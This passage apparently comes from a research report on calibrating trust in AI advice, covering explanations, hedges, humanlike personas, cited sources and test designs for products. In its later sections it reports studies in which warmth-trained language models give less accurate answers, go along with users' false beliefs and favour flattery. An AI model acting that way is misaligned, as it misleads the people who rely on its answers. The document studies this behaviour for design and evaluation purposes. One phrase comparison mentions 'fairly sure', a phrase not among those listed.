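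Even this may be an overestimate, because studies with a high risk of bias reported larger benefits. The gain over advice alone was 0.28 in those studies and 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, where it was not significantly different from zero. The type of explanation made no detectable difference. Highlighting the important features, giving similar examples and showing what would have changed the answer all had small average effects, between −0.02 and 0.11.

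Haag left out studies in which people had to predict the AI's output, so his result doesn't contradict the finding that people can predict a simple, visible model better. But given his result, adding a typical explanation to an AI's advice is unlikely to improve decisions much.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

A defender of explanations could reply that many of these explanations didn't make the AI's answers easier to check. To check whether an AI has understood a beer review, a person has to read the review, with or without highlights. Highlights can also make it easier to accept an answer without checking it, since, as Bansal and colleagues point out, someone might read a highlighted first sentence, stop there and miss the negative ending.

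An address reader could help the clerk more by showing her an enlarged picture of the handwriting next to its reading. Suppose this cuts the cost of a check from 1 unit to 0.2, and a misdirected parcel still costs 50. Checking is then worthwhile if the reader misreads more than 0.4% of labels, rather than more than 2%. The clerk benefits without having to predict the reader's mistakes, because she can see them when they happen. But the picture has to come from the parcel. If the reader only displays a message that it detected a 7, she has nothing to compare the message with.

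The apartment experiments give this reply some indirect support. The note about unusual apartments directed people's attention and nearly removed the harm that visible figures had done. However, it did not make the check quicker or make the visible model better than the hidden one.

The experiments on choosing between uncrewed vehicles come closer to testing whether easier checking helps, because their more transparent displays spared people some calculation. With these displays, people usually decided faster and accepted more good advice, but they did not reject more bad advice. So there is reason to think that easier checking saves time, but less reason to think that it helps people catch more errors. A direct test would give two groups the same information, make it quicker for one group to verify, and compare how much wrong advice each group rejects.

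### A test to run before release

Suppose the email company is deciding whether to highlight the words that led its filter to mark a message as spam. It could randomly assign users to see no highlights, the real highlights, or highlights on randomly chosen words. If random highlights make the filter feel as predictable as real ones do, the feeling comes from the presence of an explanation, not its content.

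All three groups see the same 20 messages and the filter's decisions. They then see 20 new messages without decisions or highlights, half of which the filter puts in the wrong place. For each new message, the company asks users where it belongs and where the filter will put it. A user who always gives the same answer to both questions expects the filter to agree with her, so she has learned nothing about its errors. The company should score each user's predictions separately for messages the filter gets right and messages it gets wrong. After making their predictions, users rate the six statements.

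In the last part, users see the filter's decisions on 20 more messages and either keep or reverse each one. The groups that had highlights before have them again. The company records how long users take and how many right and wrong decisions they keep. This shows whether the highlights help users check the filter's decisions, even if they don't help users predict them.

| Correct predictions with real highlights | Perceived predictability | What the company should do |
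|---|---|---|
| More | Higher | Release them, unless users also keep more wrong decisions |
| No change | Higher | Redesign or drop them, since they create false confidence |
| More | No change | Release them on the same condition, and tell users what they can now predict |
| No change | No change | Keep them only if they make checking faster or more accurate |

"No change" means little if the groups are small. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d percentage points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

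n = 16s² ÷ d²

people, where s is the standard deviation of individual scores. If s is 15 points, the company needs about 36 people per group to detect a 10-point improvement and 144 to detect a 5-point one.

The company should also run the test on a version of the filter that decides at random on one message in five. Users should rate this version as less predictable. If they don't, as happened with the restaurant reviews, the company can't rely on those ratings to detect when a future update makes the filter erratic. It will have to keep asking users to predict the filter's decisions and scoring their predictions.

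## Fluent, humanlike and novel systems

Users who can't tell whether a system is erratic may judge it by how it looks and sounds. A fluent answer, a friendly voice or a reputation as the latest technology can raise trust without any evidence that the system works.

### Three routes to trust

Lee and See describe three processes by which people turn information into trust. In the analytic process, a person weighs evidence about how likely the system is to succeed. In the analogical process, she puts the system in a category and trusts it as much as she trusts other things in that category. In the affective process, her trust follows her feelings, such as unease when the system does something she didn't expect.

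For example, a man asks an AI assistant whether he can take two medicines together. If he trusts the answer because he remembers that the assistant was right about nine of the last ten medicines he looked up, he is using the analytic route. If he trusts it as he would a doctor because it reads like a doctor's letter, he is using the analogical route. If he trusts it because it begins by sympathising with his headache and he feels reassured, he is using the affective route. Only the first reason is evidence of the assistant's accuracy.

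People can't rely on analysis alone, because it takes more effort than they can usually spare. Lee and See also think that feelings influence analysis more than the reverse, so a pleasant first impression may affect which evidence a user looks for and how she interprets it.

Hearsay can affect trust through the analogical route. People tend to respond more slowly to an alarm that has often been false. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues that Lee and See cite, gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect.

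Tone affects trust mainly through the affective route. Lee and See note that people judge each other's trustworthiness from facial expressions and from how others talk. This is reasonable with human speakers, since a hesitant voice may reveal doubt. A synthetic voice sounds equally calm whether the answer is right or wrong, unless a developer has linked its tone to the answer's accuracy.

### Names, voices and faces

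In 2014, Waytz and colleagues had people ride in a simulated self-driving car, which for some of them had a name and a human voice. People trusted the car more when it had the name and voice, although neither was evidence of how well it drove. The study measured trust but not calibration, so it doesn't show whether people trusted either version of the car too much.

De Visser and colleagues published experiments in 2016 in which more and less humanlike agents gave people advice that became less reliable over time. Trust in the more humanlike agents fell less. This design comes closer to testing calibration because the researchers controlled how far reliability fell, but a smaller fall in trust can mean better or worse calibration. Suppose the share of correct advice drops from 90% to 60%. If users of a plain computer lower their expectations to 60%, they are well calibrated, and users of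 a humanlike agent who lower theirs only to 80% overtrust it. But if the computer's users lower theirs to 30%, the humanlike agent's users are better calibrated.

Believing that a system is human may also change how people act on their trust. In a 2000 experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues, which Lee and See describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew that an automatic controller would take over, while others thought the same controller was another operator. Trust was more strongly related to the decision to delegate among participants who knew the controller was automatic. Those who thought it was a person also delegated more if they believed that others saw them as untrustworthy. Designers who give a system a human persona should therefore record what users do, because trust ratings may then predict it less well.

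### Long answers and confident answers

Language models, the programs behind AI assistants, write fluently whether or not they are right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge such answers from the wording alone. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from various academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

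The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities that a model assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities. The researchers measured calibration with the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |average confidence − share correct|

To calculate it, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence, found the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by n/N, where n is the number of answers in the group and N is the total. If a person is 90% confident in 60 answers and gets 60% of them right, and is 50% confident in another 40 and gets half of them right, her error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18.

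People's estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were overconfident in the models. Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% right, so someone who expected a model's usual accuracy would probably have overestimated how well it did.

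People also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, which the choice of questions explains less easily. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities contained useful information that was missing from the text.

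In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the answer sounded and how long it was. Long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants were more confident in longer answers but no better at telling which were right, scoring 54% on the same measure with long explanations and 57% with the shortest responses.

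Participants also had less confidence in answers that sounded less sure, so wording could convey a model's real uncertainty. To estimate the benefit, the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing data, and no participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who used such an assistant for weeks might learn to rely more on its wording.

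Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps users only if they can find a better one. Even in the matched cases, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

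### What "I'm not sure" does

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which answered four of the eight correctly. For one group, half of its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with a general hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The answers were otherwise identical, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the opening words.

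When the AI used no hedges, people agreed with it 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. General hedges had smaller effects, which were not significant. People who never saw the AI were the most accurate, with 74.2% right.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was right. It could still help by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants said they had relied on their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

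An exploratory analysis separated right and wrong answers:

| | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, without a hedge | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| Right answers accepted, with a hedge | 89.2% | 83.1% |
| Wrong answers rejected, without a hedge | 43.6% | 32.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected, with a hedge | 52.0% | 48.0% |

People who saw no hedges rejected 33.0% of the wrong answers. When a wrong answer had no hedge, the general-hedge group rejected about the same share, but the first-person group rejected more. "I'm not sure" may therefore have made people warier of the whole system, while "It's not clear" mainly affected the answers it introduced. Participants' explanations fit this reading, since 20.7% of the first-person group attributed the AI's uncertainty to its own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the general group. Although Kim and colleagues found a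 larger overall effect for first-person wording, general wording may produce trust with better temporal specificity. These estimates are imprecise, so the comparison needs a direct test.

Random hedges would be a poor choice for a more accurate system. A first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. At these rates, it would lower users' overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For general hedges, the threshold is about 57%. A hedge that appeared mostly on wrong answers would avoid much of this loss.

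The exact wording of an answer's opening also affects reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I am sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Small differences between phrases may be due to chance. All the figures are multiples of 4%, which would fit only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could reflect only four people's choices. Designers would do better to use two or three phrases with clearly different effects than a dozen that differ slightly.

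### Supporting details and links

Language models usually follow an answer with reasons that support it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations, and links to sources, help people judge answers. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model that was right half the time.

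| Response contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence when the model was wrong (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

People given only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations made people accept more of both. Adding sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

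At the rates in the table, however, adding an explanation to the sources would raise users' overall accuracy if the model were right more than about 57% of the time, because users would accept more of its right answers. They would also accept more of its wrong answers, so a designer who expects those to do serious harm might still leave the explanation out.

Sources can also increase trust without being read. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one, and several wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible. This is trust by the analogical route, because an answer with references looks like other writing that has been checked. Participants were more confident in their final answers when they had sources, even if the model was wrong. When the model was wrong, they got 37.0% of the questions right if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't, though the people who clicked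 may have been more careful anyway. Every link in this experiment led to a real and relevant page. Fake or irrelevant links could make an answer seem just as credible without helping people find its errors.

### Answers that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in the 2025 experiment contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

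The difference may partly reflect the questions, since only three had contradictory explanations and the researchers didn't create the contradictions. Those explanations also contained the facts people needed to find the right answer, so the more striking result is that about 70% of participants accepted an answer that the next few lines disproved.

Contradictions can also appear between answers. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. Some participants took inconsistent replies as a sign that ChatGPT was unreliable. The researchers cite earlier findings that disagreement between several responses can reduce overreliance, and suggest pointing out such disagreement to users.

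Asking an assistant the same question twice is a useful check, but the result is easier to interpret when the answers differ. For example, an assistant might answer 100 yes-or-no questions, always getting 70 right and 10 wrong and answering the other 20 at random, so that it is right 80% of the time. If a user asks every question twice, she will get different answers to about 10 of them. Her first answer to those will be right only half the time, so she has reason to check them elsewhere. The answers to the other 90 will match, and about 75 of those will be right, or 83%, which is only three points better than asking once.

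Users can't see this evidence when a product shows only one polished answer. The developer could generate several answers in the background and warn the user when the answers differ in substance. Differences in wording alone should not trigger the warning, or users will learn to disregard it.

### Warmth can change the answers

The experiments on hedges and explanations kept the model's answer fixed while varying how it was presented. In a real product, changing the style may also change the answers. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warmer models the same questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

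The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 4.9 on trivia, and an average of 7.4 in the main statistical model. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), announcing the *Nature* version, say that training chatbots to sound warmer makes them "up to 30% less accurate". For designers, the average is the better guide to what to expect on ordinary questions.

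Warmth, rather than the extra training, seems to have caused the errors. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same conversations, they did about as well as the original models or better. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, also led to more errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. The models trained to be warm did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

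The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." A warm assistant may therefore be harder to predict, because its manner stays steady while its answers depend on the user's mood and opinions. Two colleagues who ask the same question could get different answers because one sounds unhappy.

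Ibrahim and colleagues tested only models, so their experiment doesn't show whether people trusted the warm versions more. But a change of personality, like any other update, can make what users have learned about a model out of date.

Users can't be expected to complain about this. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, a study in *Science* found that participants preferred flattering chatbots to more candid ones, even when the flattering ones gave bad advice. That result doesn't measure calibration, but it means that a developer who asks users which style they prefer may end up choosing the less accurate one.

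### Novelty

A system is new to a user when she has little evidence about it, so the effect of novelty is hard to separate from that of inexperience. Her early trust has to come from other sources, and Lee and See list her general tendency to trust, her experience of similar situations, and gossip. Labels can also matter. Nass and Moon (2000) reported that people thought a television set that showed only news provided better content than one that showed all kinds of programmes.

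High expectations can make the first errors more damaging, which may be why people overreacted to the aid's mistakes in Dzindolet and colleagues' 2003 study. Some loss of trust is rational. If a user expects a new assistant to be right 99% of the time and it gets two of its first ten answers wrong, she should lower her expectations to something like 90%. An assistant that is right 99% of the time would get at least two of ten wrong less than 1% of the time, while one that is right 90% of the time would do so about 26% of the time. She would be overreacting if she stopped using it, but her original mistake was to expect 99%.

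Some evidence suggests that familiarity can raise trust more than novelty does. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Zuboff likewise found more trust among factory operators who had already worked with computer systems. But these groups differed in other ways, and pilots had good reason to trust the automation they knew, so neither result isolates the effect of novelty.

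The experiments on hedges and explanations can't show whether first impressions fade, because each participant had only one short session. A researcher could give two groups the same assistant, tell one that it came out last week and the other that it has been in service for three years, and follow both for several months. If the groups' trust differed at the start and the difference then disappeared, that would be a novelty effect. If trust fell in both groups together, experience with the assistant's errors would be a better explanation.

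Users' high trust in a product during its first week is weak evidence that their trust is well calibrated, so a company should wait until users have seen some errors before treating their ratings as conclusive. It can also moderate expectations at launch by showing a few typical mistakes along with the successes.

### When style is informative

Designers need not make systems curt and mechanical. Wording is often the most convenient way to express uncertainty, and Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that people understand it. Lee and See also cite Miller's 2002 suggestion that computers should follow an etiquette suited to their role, because it helps people infer how the automation will perform. They warn that etiquette can also create false expectations. For example, people would expect too much of an assistant with a surgeon's manner but a first-year medical student's knowledge.

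Good etiquette can include being accurate about what one knows. Lee and See mention the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include not saying things without evidence. An assistant that follows this maxim is more polite, and users can more easily calibrate their trust in it.

A stable character could help users predict a system if it matches stable behaviour. For example, if a "cautious" assistant always refers questions about drug doses to a pharmacist, its users can learn one word instead of a list of rules. A designer can test this by scoring users' predictions of the assistant's behaviour. Asking them whether it seems predictable isn't enough, as Schuff and colleagues' experiment with restaurant reviews showed.

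### Testing style separately from accuracy

Suppose an insurance company has an AI assistant that tells employees what its policies cover, and wants to know whether to make it sound warmer. It can start by collecting 20 right and 10 wrong answers from the assistant and writing each in a plain and a warm style. Both versions of an answer should have the same facts, sources, hedges and length, and someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should check this.

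Each employee should see only one style, because a persona may affect how people treat the system as a whole, as first-person hedges seemed to do. The employee either accepts each answer or looks up the policy. The main measure is the share of wrong answers that employees accept in each style. The company should also record the share of right answers that employees accept and ask them how much they like and trust the assistant.

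The company needs about 364 decisions about wrong answers for each style (16 × 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 0.1²) to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in how often employees accept wrong answers. It needs more in practice because one person's decisions tend to be alike. If each employee judges 10 wrong answers and those decisions have a correlation of 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, to about 692 decisions, or 70 employees per style.

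If employees like the warm version more but accept no more wrong answers, the warmth itself is probably harmless. If they accept more of both right and wrong answers, the style has made them more willing to agree but no better at telling them apart. The company could then add hedges that match the assistant's actual confidence and see whether employees reject more of the wrong answers.

The company also has to test the assistant it would release, because a warm model may give different answers. It should put the same questions to the plain and warm versions several times, including some from users who sound upset or state a false belief. Suppose the plain assistant is right 90% of the time and employees accept 30% of its wrong answers. Employees then accept 3 wrong answers in every 100 the assistant gives. If warmth raises the acceptance rate to 40%, the number rises to 4. If warmth also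 lowers accuracy by 7.4 points, the average drop in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the number rises to about 7.
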